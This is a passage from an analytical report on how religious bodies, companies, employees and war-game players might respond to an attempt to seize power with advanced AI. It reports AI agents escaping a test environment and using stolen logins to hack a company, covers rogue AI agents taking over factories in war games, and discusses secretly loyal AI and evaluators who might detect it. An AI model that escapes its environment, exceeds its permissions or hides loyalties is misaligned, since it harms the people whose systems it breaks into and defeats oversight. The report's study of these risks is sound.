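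The Polish Church trained its own priests and chose its own bishops, so it could survive the arrest of its leader. It also had a head in Rome whom the Polish government could neither arrest nor replace. But German Catholics had a pope too, so foreign ties were not enough. Moral authority probably mattered more. Nearly all Poles were Catholic, and many saw the Church as the nation's defender against a government that Moscow had imposed. Only about a third of Germans were Catholic, and many of them admired Hitler.

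Poland's communist government was also less willing to kill people than the Nazis had been. Its secret policemen murdered a popular priest, Jerzy Popiełuszko, in 1984, but the Nazis had killed close to a fifth of Poland's priests. The Church might have achieved much less against a more ruthless government.

Other religions have a similarly mixed record. Iran's Shia clergy had their own mosques and income, and in 1978 their followers copied cassettes of sermons by the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini. The clergy helped bring down the shah, then set up a dictatorship of their own. Buddhist monks led marches against Myanmar's generals in 2007, but after the 2021 coup some senior monks appeared in public with the generals.

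A group with advanced AI could watch churches more easily. It could trace secret printers and couriers, and forge letters from bishops. It might also have less reason to care what believers thought. Bishop Galen survived because Hitler needed Catholic soldiers and workers, but a ruler with robot soldiers would not need them.

### What religious bodies have said about AI

The Catholic Church has made the most far-reaching institutional response to AI of any major religious body, according to RealClearReligion's *Pope Leo and the ‘Babel Syndrome’* (2026). Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The day after signing it, he set up a commission on AI that unites seven Vatican institutions. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, according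 to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Rerum Novarum* defended workers against the owners of industry, so the date suggests that the pope sees AI partly as a question of who holds economic power.

*Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document from January 2025, raised concerns about a few companies holding so much power over AI. It also objected to weapons that pick and strike targets without direct human intervention, and warned that people might turn AI into an idol.

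The pope's views on war have since brought him into conflict with the American government. Contending Modernities' *A Tale of Two Cities* discusses *Magnifica Humanitas* alongside his public dispute with President Trump, and points to the American use of AI from Palantir and Anthropic to plan strikes on Iran. Wysocki (2026) notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had also spoken of an AI pause long before that September's uproar over the idea.

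With about 1.4 billion members, the Church could make it easier for politicians in many countries to support a pause. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) argues that the encyclical puts the Church in a position to influence the debate. The Church has far less influence in China, where the state supervises every legal religious organisation. Since 2018 the Vatican and the Chinese government have jointly chosen the country's bishops under an agreement whose text is secret. Critics compare the agreement to the concordat.

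No one leader speaks for evangelical Protestants, but some of their organisations have addressed AI and political power directly. In 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles that nobody should use AI to violate human rights and that people should never hand governing authority to an AI, however advanced. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two prominent evangelical supporters of Trump, wanted the United States to win the AI race, but in May 2025 they wrote to him to warn against building smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

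The Orthodox Patriarch Kirill of Moscow warned in 2019 that the Antichrist would be a person at the head of the worldwide web who controlled all of humanity, and he concluded that there should be no single centre of control. Yet Kirill has been one of President Putin's most loyal supporters, so a religious leader can fear worldwide control and still support an autocrat at home.

Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist leaders have mostly spoken about AI through joint declarations. The main one is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Muslim and Jewish representatives signed it in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders followed at Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles, such as transparency and impartiality, are too general to settle what believers should do if somebody used AI to seize power. No major body in these religions appears to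 have addressed that question specifically, which may be because none of the religions has a central authority to speak for all its members. Their members might still act without such guidance.

### The Antichrist as world ruler

The Book of Revelation describes a beast with authority over every nation. People must worship a statue of it that can speak, and nobody can buy or sell without its mark. Many Christians identify the beast with the Antichrist, an enemy of Christ who appears before the end of the world. A group that took over the world with talking machines and controlled every payment would fit this description fairly well. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. Many Muslims expect a similar figure, a deceiver called the Dajjal.

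Jews and Muslims also reject the worship of anything people have made. If a ruler told people to obey an AI in everything, believers who never think about the Antichrist could still see this as idolatry.

Such beliefs could make compromise impossible. Like the state in the worked example that expected destruction, a believer who thinks submission means damnation fears something much worse than subjection, and the group could offer nothing to change his mind. But he might refuse to submit and still not attack anyone. Revelation praises people who endure and die for their faith, and many Christians would take that as a call to martyrdom. Such beliefs could therefore lead to boycotts and underground churches as easily as to armies.

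Religious authorities can also calm such fears. Around 2000, many Russian believers refused new taxpayer numbers because they thought these might be the mark of the beast, and a theological commission of the Russian Orthodox Church had to reassure them. In 2024, however, a council headed by Kirill called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and cast Russia as the "restrainer", the force that holds back the Antichrist in one of Paul's letters. If a nuclear-armed government saw a foreign AI project in these terms, it would have a religious reason for a preventive war as well as a strategic one.

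### Peter Thiel's opposite reading

People who oppose limits on AI can also appeal to fear of the Antichrist. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) called them "surprisingly libertarian", with warnings about government overreach and a one-world state.

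Thiel starts by noting that older Christian fiction doesn't make clear how the Antichrist takes over the world. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* quotes him pointing out that the Antichrist has only one lifetime to do it. Thiel thinks the Antichrist would win by frightening people. In a New York Times interview quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he said the Antichrist would talk "about existential risk nonstop" until people accept a world government to protect them from AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Thiel also thinks the world needs technological growth. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his argument that the world should accept more risk from AI because stagnation leads people to fight over limited resources and only AI seems able to end the stagnation.

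On this view, AI safety campaigners are helping the Antichrist without knowing it. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Thiel calls them "legionnaires" and counts Yudkowsky among them. In July 2026 he also criticized Pope Leo, saying that the pope was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists because regulation would slow down American AI, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. Catholics had already objected that March, when Thiel repeated his lectures near the Vatican. Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026).

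Part of Thiel's worry is reasonable. Caplan shares it on secular grounds, and a worldwide halt to AI would give its inspectors a lot of power. But Thiel overlooks the routes to power that Forethought describes, in which a small group can take power without a treaty because it controls the AI. Inspections and audits are among the few things that might expose such a group.

Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel, although he does not think the theology is insincere. He also thinks it ends the debate over AI rules, since nobody can hold that debate in good faith with people they consider servants of the Antichrist. A group seizing power could use the same language against its inspectors. Its opponents might then call the group the Antichrist, and each side would have a religious reason not to give in.

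Thiel draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist wins over most Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted, such as a restored papacy for Catholics. A clever group seems more likely to court religious leaders this way than to persecute them openly, and the approach worked for Hitler in 1933.

### Are religious wars harder to end?

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft has probably done the most to measure how religion affects civil wars. Sedaca, in *Syria*, cites her finding that religious civil wars last 105 months on average, compared with 81 for other civil wars. Fighting starts again after 26% of religious civil wars and 12% of others. In *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars*, Toft (2021) reports that religion was a central or peripheral issue in 20 of the 28 civil wars still going on at the end of 2014.

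Averages like these do not show that religion made the wars longer. Religious wars may last longer because they attract more foreign fighters and money, or because they take place in weaker states. It is also hard to decide which wars are religious. Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024), in *Getting Religion Wrong*, point out that Toft classified 41 civil wars as centrally religious but, in her own notes, described religion's role in 19 of them as ambiguous or disputed. One is the war in Iraq after 2003, where the first insurgents were mainly former members of Saddam's party. Bormann and colleagues find that groups divided by language are at least as likely to fight as groups divided by religion, but they do not test Toft's results on how long wars last.

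The two sides' demands seem to matter more than their faiths. In *Fighting with Faith*, Svensson (2007) studied internal conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Negotiations were significantly less likely to end a conflict if either side had made explicitly religious demands, but it made no difference whether the two sides came from different religions. Svensson attributes this to people coming to see sacred demands as indivisible. Believers may refuse the trades that, in Fearon's view, usually let states settle disputes over indivisible issues.

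Shared religion doesn't seem to do much to keep the peace either. According to Sustainable Security's *Religion, Civil War and Peace* (2017), it does not make peace last longer after ethnic civil wars.

A Swedish research project studied conflicts in which at least one side had declared Islamist aims. Its final report, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, says these conflicts are less likely than others to end and more likely to restart. But the researchers attribute this largely to outside forces, such as foreign support and governments' counter-terrorism policies. In fourteen cases, Islamist armed groups founded political parties as part of a move to peaceful politics. Even "cosmic wars", which the fighters see as a struggle between world-views, end under the same conditions as other wars.

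Islamic State shows how flexible apocalyptic belief can be. It named its magazine after Dabiq, a Syrian town where prophecy placed a great battle near the end of time. When Turkish-backed rebels approached Dabiq in October 2016, the group's fighters withdrew after little resistance, and it said the great battle would come later.

All this evidence comes from civil wars, so it is a rough guide to a struggle over control of the world. It suggests that if leaders called a technological power grab the work of the Antichrist, the conflict would probably be harder to settle by negotiation. It gives much less reason to think religion would start a war.

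### The Artilect War

A war over AI could also resemble a religious war without involving any traditional religion. Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted one in his book *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect" is a godlike machine, far more intelligent than any human. In a 2008 paper that restates the argument, he expects "Cosmists" to want to build artilects as a kind of "scientist's religion", and "Terrans" to oppose them for fear that artilects would exterminate humanity. He predicts that the two groups will fight a war late this century that kills billions.

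His technical forecast was wrong in its details. He expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, which would let a hand-held device process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, compared with about 10¹⁶ for a human brain. No such device exists, and speed alone would not make a device intelligent. He also expected engineers to copy the brain and evolve its circuits, whereas today's leading AI systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. But machines far more intelligent than people look much more plausible now than they did in 2008, and they may arrive well before the date he predicted for the war.

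De Garis's next step, in which humanity splits into two bitterly opposed camps, has weak support. When he asked his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, they usually divided somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60, but people who attend such lectures are not typical of the public. The Future of Life Institute's poll of American adults found a far less even split, with very few wanting to rush ahead. De Garis also says that most people, himself included, are "highly ambivalent", and ambivalent people are unlikely to fight a war of extermination.

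He was more perceptive about why AI would be hard to stop. He expected it to become an enormous industry, and thought that neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead. Both predictions look right in 2026. But they weaken the rest of his argument, because if both militaries want AI, the Terrans have no army, and a war between the United States and China over AI would have Cosmists in charge on both sides.

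De Garis then expects assassinations of chief executives and arson at robot factories. The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home closely resembles the attacks he predicts, though such attacks have been rare so far.

Next, the Terrans strike before the artilects become too strong to defeat. This is the logic of preventive war, and it is sound up to a point. However, de Garis has them seize a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century, and kill millions of Cosmists. If they succeeded, the Terrans would themselves have taken control of the world. There is little sign of a world government, though, and mass murder would be a poor way to stop AI, since a few chip factories are much harder to replace than most engineers.

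The estimate of billions of deaths comes from extending a graph with three points: 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If deaths grew exponentially from the first point to 75 million in 1942, the same growth rate would give nearly 7 billion deaths in a war in 2080. But the result depends heavily on which wars the graph includes. It omits China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people around 1857. Starting the curve there gives about 640 million deaths in 2080.

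The graph also shows only how deadly a great war might be, not whether one will happen. On de Garis's trend, a major war in 2010 would have killed almost 700 million people, but no war since 1945 has come close to the death toll of the Second World War.

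## What would companies do?

Companies that build AI would probably be on several sides of a real technological power grab, although de Garis puts them on one side of his war. One company might be trying to take power itself. Others might supply the group seizing power with chips, data centres or software, perhaps without knowing its plans. Competitors could try to stop that group or race to take power first. Many firms with no part in the struggle, such as banks and supermarkets, would have to decide how to deal with whoever won.

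### Who could cut off a takeover?

Companies can often act sooner than a government can impose sanctions, because they already control things that the group needs.

| What the company controls | How soon a cut-off would hurt | How the group could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips, and the machines that make them | Months to years | Use the chips it already has |
| Rented cloud computing | Minutes to days | Move to another provider, or seize the data centre |
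| Satellite and internet connections | Minutes | Use a network of its own |
| Payments | Days | Use a domestic payment system |
| Access to an AI model | Minutes | Run a copy it has already obtained |

In January 2021, after supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before shutting off its servers. Parler took five weeks to return with another host. An Israeli military intelligence unit coped much better when Microsoft cut off some of its services in 2025. The Guardian had reported that August that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut the services seven weeks after the report, but by then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

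A group with several possible suppliers needs only one of them to agree. If each of three cloud companies were 70% likely to refuse, independently of the others, there would be only a 34% chance that all three refused. ASML's refusal would matter much more, because no other company could replace its most advanced chip-printing machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable these machines remotely, but that would only stop the production of new chips. Nvidia, which designed most of the AI chips already in use, said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

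*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million of those chips. If a group captured one million of them, and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the chips would together reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 42 minutes.

An embargo would matter more in a long contest. Suppose the group and its rivals started with equal computing power. If each year a tenth of the group's chips failed and its rivals doubled their stock, the group would have about a fifth of its rivals' computing power after two years. So an embargo might prevent the group from keeping its lead, but it probably wouldn't stop a takeover that needed only a few months. To stop a takeover that fast, suppliers would have to refuse to sell to the group before it had its chips, when they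 had the least reason to suspect it.

The faster cut-offs work only while the supplier controls its own buildings. A company that tried to seize power against its government's wishes would be quite vulnerable to them, but a president who tried it could send the police to the data centre and order the staff to turn the servers back on.

### Business under the Nazis

German companies had a good deal of leverage over Hitler because he could not rearm without them, but they hardly used it. On 20 February 1933, three weeks after he became chancellor, he told about two dozen leading businessmen that private enterprise could not survive under democracy. His aides then asked them for money, and they gave more than 2 million Reichsmarks for the last multi-party election of his rule. The historian Henry Turner argued in 1985 that big business had done little before that meeting to bring Hitler to power.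 If so, most of these men were adapting to a ruler they had not chosen.

Adapting led some companies to commit terrible crimes. The chemical company IG Farben gave the largest sum at that meeting. From 1941 it used prisoners to build a synthetic rubber plant next to Auschwitz, and many thousands of them died. An American tribunal convicted 13 of its managers in 1948, but none was sentenced to more than eight years in prison.

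Hugo Junkers, an aircraft maker who disliked the Nazis, did not adapt. In 1933 the government wanted his factories for its secret air force and threatened him with treason charges until he gave up his patents and most of his shares. He died in 1935. The company kept his name and made dive-bombers.

Historians disagree about how typical Junkers was. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner (2006) found that companies could often turn down a government contract without punishment, and that officials usually offered better terms instead. Peter Hayes replied that businessmen knew what the state could do to them, so they had less freedom than the contracts suggest. Both could be right about different companies. The regime got most of what it wanted with profitable orders and an occasional threat, and a group that controlled a rich country could use both.

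### Leaving Russia

Foreign companies should find it easier to refuse, because their owners and most of their customers live outside the ruler's reach. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this under unusually favourable conditions, because Western governments and the public wanted companies to leave and Russia was a small market for most of them.

Estimates of how many companies left Russia depend on whether researchers count promises to cut back or completed exits. A team at Yale listed more than 1,000 companies that had publicly promised to cut back in Russia by more than sanctions required. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani counted completed exits and found that, of 1,404 companies from the European Union and the G7 countries that had owned subsidiaries in Russia, only about 120 (8.5%) had got rid of at least one by late November 2022. The Yale team disputed that study,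 but a later count by the Kyiv School of Economics also found that only about one foreign company in eight had left completely by 2025.

Some companies stayed in Russia for the money, while others found it hard to leave. Russia made sellers accept at most half of what their business was worth, and later even less. In July 2023 it took control of the local operations of Danone and Carlsberg. Visa and Mastercard suspended operations in Russia within two weeks of the invasion, but Russians could still pay by card inside the country because Russia had built its own payment system after a cut-off in 2014. A group that expected an embargo could prepare in the same way.

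### Starlink in Ukraine

A company can decide much faster when one person makes the decisions. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. Musk turned it on the same day, and Ukraine's army soon depended on it.

In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. He refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage shut down in parts of southern Ukraine during an offensive that autumn, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

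Starlink also shows that captured hardware is of little use if it depends on a service its provider can cut off. Russian troops used smuggled Starlink terminals for years, but many units lost their connections in February 2026, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. An AI chip does not need its maker's permission to run, so it is much more useful to whoever captures it.

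Musk may have been right to worry about escalation over Crimea. But no voter or government had authorized him to make that decision, and a company that can stop an attack by refusing its services can also help one side win. Letting suppliers block a dictator carries the risk that they could also block an elected government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That was the main issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic would not let the department use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It rejected Hegseth's terms on 26 February, the day before his deadline. In March he designated the company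 a supply chain risk and excluded its products from military systems.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and he and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives. Hegseth had issued designations against Anthropic under two different laws, so the case went to two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the designations as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

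On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority feared that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

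An AI company can refuse its own government, but Anthropic says its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon still had a supplier, because OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, so the companies may have disagreed less than the timing suggests. Even so, a government planning a takeover would notice how quickly it could replace a company that refused.

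Switching took longer. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove software it had called a significant risk, which suggests that an AI system is hard to remove from an organisation that relies on it. A supplier that withdrew during a coup could therefore cause serious disruption. But the judges' worry about sudden shutdowns gives every government a reason to demand software that its supplier can't turn off. If governments get such software, companies will have lost this leverage before anyone attempts a takeover.

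### Could rivals hold back together?

A company that slows down alone may lose the race. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down together. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed.

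According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have offices and laptops inside AI companies and nearly as much access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such evaluators might notice an attempt to build secretly loyal AI. Amodei also hoped for an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he considered much harder to achieve. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast. This is plausible if its rivals also slow down.

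Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Then, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that customers would get less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together but don't mind if one does so on its own. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

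Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman thought the companies could begin talking without one. The plaintiffs' concern is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies could also protect their profits or shut out newcomers. But the same law could discourage cloud companies from jointly refusing to serve a customer they suspected of planning a takeover. Their lawyers might advise each company to decide alone, and the customer could keep operating if just one continued to serve it. A government that wasn't behind the takeover could grant the companies an exemption.

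In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised a different response to the pressure to race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within the next two years.

OpenAI does not seem to have formally repealed this promise, but there is little sign that it affects what the company does. In early 2025 Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel prizewinners in most fields would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, and OpenAI kept competing. That did not necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safe enough, close enough and really ahead. No rival could easily sue OpenAI over the promise.

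The promise would remove a reason to cut corners in the last months of a race. But it would also put two companies' staff and chips behind a single project, and remove the competitor best placed to stop that project if its leaders planned to seize power.

### What can employees do?

If a company tried to seize power, its own staff would be the first people able to stop it. Employees can have a lot of influence, as OpenAI's showed in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. But they had used their influence to reverse a decision by the board whose job was to supervise him, so employees are not a dependable check on a popular leader.

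Even a few employees can raise the alarm. The September 2026 calls for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

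The researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The three feared that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

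OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can mishandle them, but a company hiding a plot could give the same explanation for a dismissal. Evaluators with their own access to a company's systems would help, because they would not have to rely on what employees dare to tell them. Employees can only do any of this while the company needs them. If AI replaced most of them, as in Forethought's account of secret loyalties, few might be left to resign.

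### When a company looks like an arm of the state

Foreign governments may not care much which company did what. According to a 2025 study by Xiao, which Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers saw American state power even in AlphaGo, a board-game program made by a London laboratory with an American parent company. Officials who saw AlphaGo that way would be unlikely to treat a superintelligence as a private matter.

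They would have some good reasons. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Patell and Guest note that the government could buy strategically important capabilities from companies that remain independent. The government might also become much more closely involved with the companies. Americans reason similarly about Chinese companies, partly because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to help the country's intelligence services.

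Chinese officials could find support for either view in the Anthropic dispute. An American company openly defied the defense secretary and won in one court, which they might take as evidence that the company is independent of the government. They might also notice that the government punished it severely and that another company quickly took its place.

International law is more demanding. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is generally responsible for what private people do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It also becomes responsible if it adopts their conduct as its own. In 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice later ruled that the occupation became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders endorsed it. A president who celebrated a company's attack on a foreign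 AI project could make his country responsible in the same way.

In a crisis, though, officials would act on their suspicions long before any court ruled. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information they needed for a task. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military laboratory instead, investigators might have traced the attack to an American company with a Pentagon contract. The American government could truthfully have denied involvement, but it would also have denied it if it had ordered the attack.

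China might then retaliate against the company's data centres, which are in the United States. The American government would have to decide whether to defend a company whose conduct it had not approved, and many Americans would see only a Chinese attack on their country. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat warned at the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. Russia has not destroyed any Starlink satellites, but it was already prepared to treat a private company more like an enemy state.

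A deliberate power grab by a company would be harder still for the government to explain away. The government could best show its innocence by stopping the company immediately and visibly, and perhaps by letting foreign inspectors confirm it. But it might hesitate if the company had just given it a lead over China, and Chinese officials would be watching for that hesitation.

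## What do people decide when the crisis is played out in war games?

Researchers have no real technological power grab to study, but they can invent a similar crisis and see how people handle it. In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or officials, learn about a crisis, decide what to do, and then face the next stage. Most games about AI involve more tense discussion than simulated fighting.

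War games are good at showing which options people think of, what they argue about and what they discover they don't know. They can't show how likely a war is, because the designers choose the crisis, the players are not a random sample of future leaders, and there are rarely enough games. Even if a crisis led to war 30% of the time, there would be a 12% chance that six games in a row ended peacefully.

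### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has probably run more games about advanced AI than anyone else. RAND's Rich Girven says it ran 52 games using nine scenarios in about a year, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total is now in the hundreds.

Each game takes two hours. Between ten and sixteen players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Players recommend a response and then learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. RAND writes both stages in advance, so players never find out how a rival would have reacted to their recommendation. The games can therefore suggest what American officials would want to do first, but not whether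 that response would start a war.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), written after six games, describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a feared bid for dominance. Players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

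Players disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

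This is roughly what the theory of preventive war predicts, although some players may have known the theory. It is worrying that so much depended on whether AGI really gives a durable advantage, which nobody in the room knew. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. They also had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's claim. A president who got either judgement wrong could enter a confrontation over a lead that did not exist.

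### An attack from an unknown source

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report in the same series, describes four games of Robot Insurgency, in which players did not know who they were facing. The games began with a huge cyberattack on the United States. Hijacked vehicles, drones and robots, along with failures in water and power systems, had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks.

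What players wanted to do about China depended on who they thought was responsible:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred approach to China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Invite China into a broad international coalition |
| An AI that had escaped control | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

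Players realised that they could not prepare to fight China and also ask for its close cooperation. They leaned towards aggressive measures because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right machines in time, since private companies build and run most of them.

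In the second stage, a week later, players learned that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, which had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Any group that had spent that week mobilising against China would now have needed China's help.

A group seizing power could exploit this. If it could make its own cyberattacks look Chinese for a week, the two governments most able to stop it might spend that week preparing to fight each other. Players asked for faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks, which would help as much against a human conspiracy as against a rogue AI. But a government would still have to persuade its rival that the evidence was genuine.

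### Games with a rival at the table

In the board game Intelligence Rising, other players respond to each move. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes people around a table covered with cards and dice. Usually, four teams play governments and AI companies for four to five hours. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

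Players very often used espionage to steal AI models or the secrets behind them. Companies usually sided with their own country's government, so the race tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes used force earlier in the game, mostly over Taiwan.

That is the most direct sign from any of these games that people might attack to prevent a rival's dominance. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how often it happened. Their findings rely on what the game's three lead facilitators remembered when an outside expert questioned them, and people remember wars better than uneventful games. One of the game's two stated purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have encouraged catastrophic endings.

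In many games, several teams reached extremely powerful AI at about the same time, so nobody gained sole control. This is weak evidence about the real world, because the game's designers decided how quickly AI could advance and how easily others could catch up. The games do suggest that a losing side may attack even when its rival's lead is small, perhaps because players can't be sure how small it is.

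Companies usually cooperated only when governments made them, and deception was common even after the teams had agreed to slow down. Yet good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. After years of running these games, the facilitators had become much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They had also become more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They now think that guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical to success. Patell and Guest arrived at a similar idea of restraint in a different way.

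The facilitators also noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, which is a reason to be cautious about their portrayals of Xi Jinping.

### A determined China

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, runs exercises in which one player controls the AI systems. One participant has published their impressions of two of these games. This is weak evidence, but the contrast between the games is interesting.

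In the first game, the American government was more competent and more afraid of AI than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humanity won easily. In the second game, China had these qualities instead, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AI systems won that game easily.

The participant attributes this to China having much less to bargain with. In the first game, the United States was on course to win the race, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. That looks like the bandwagoning Walt expects from weaker states. In the second game, China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead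 and did not care about the risk of an AI takeover.

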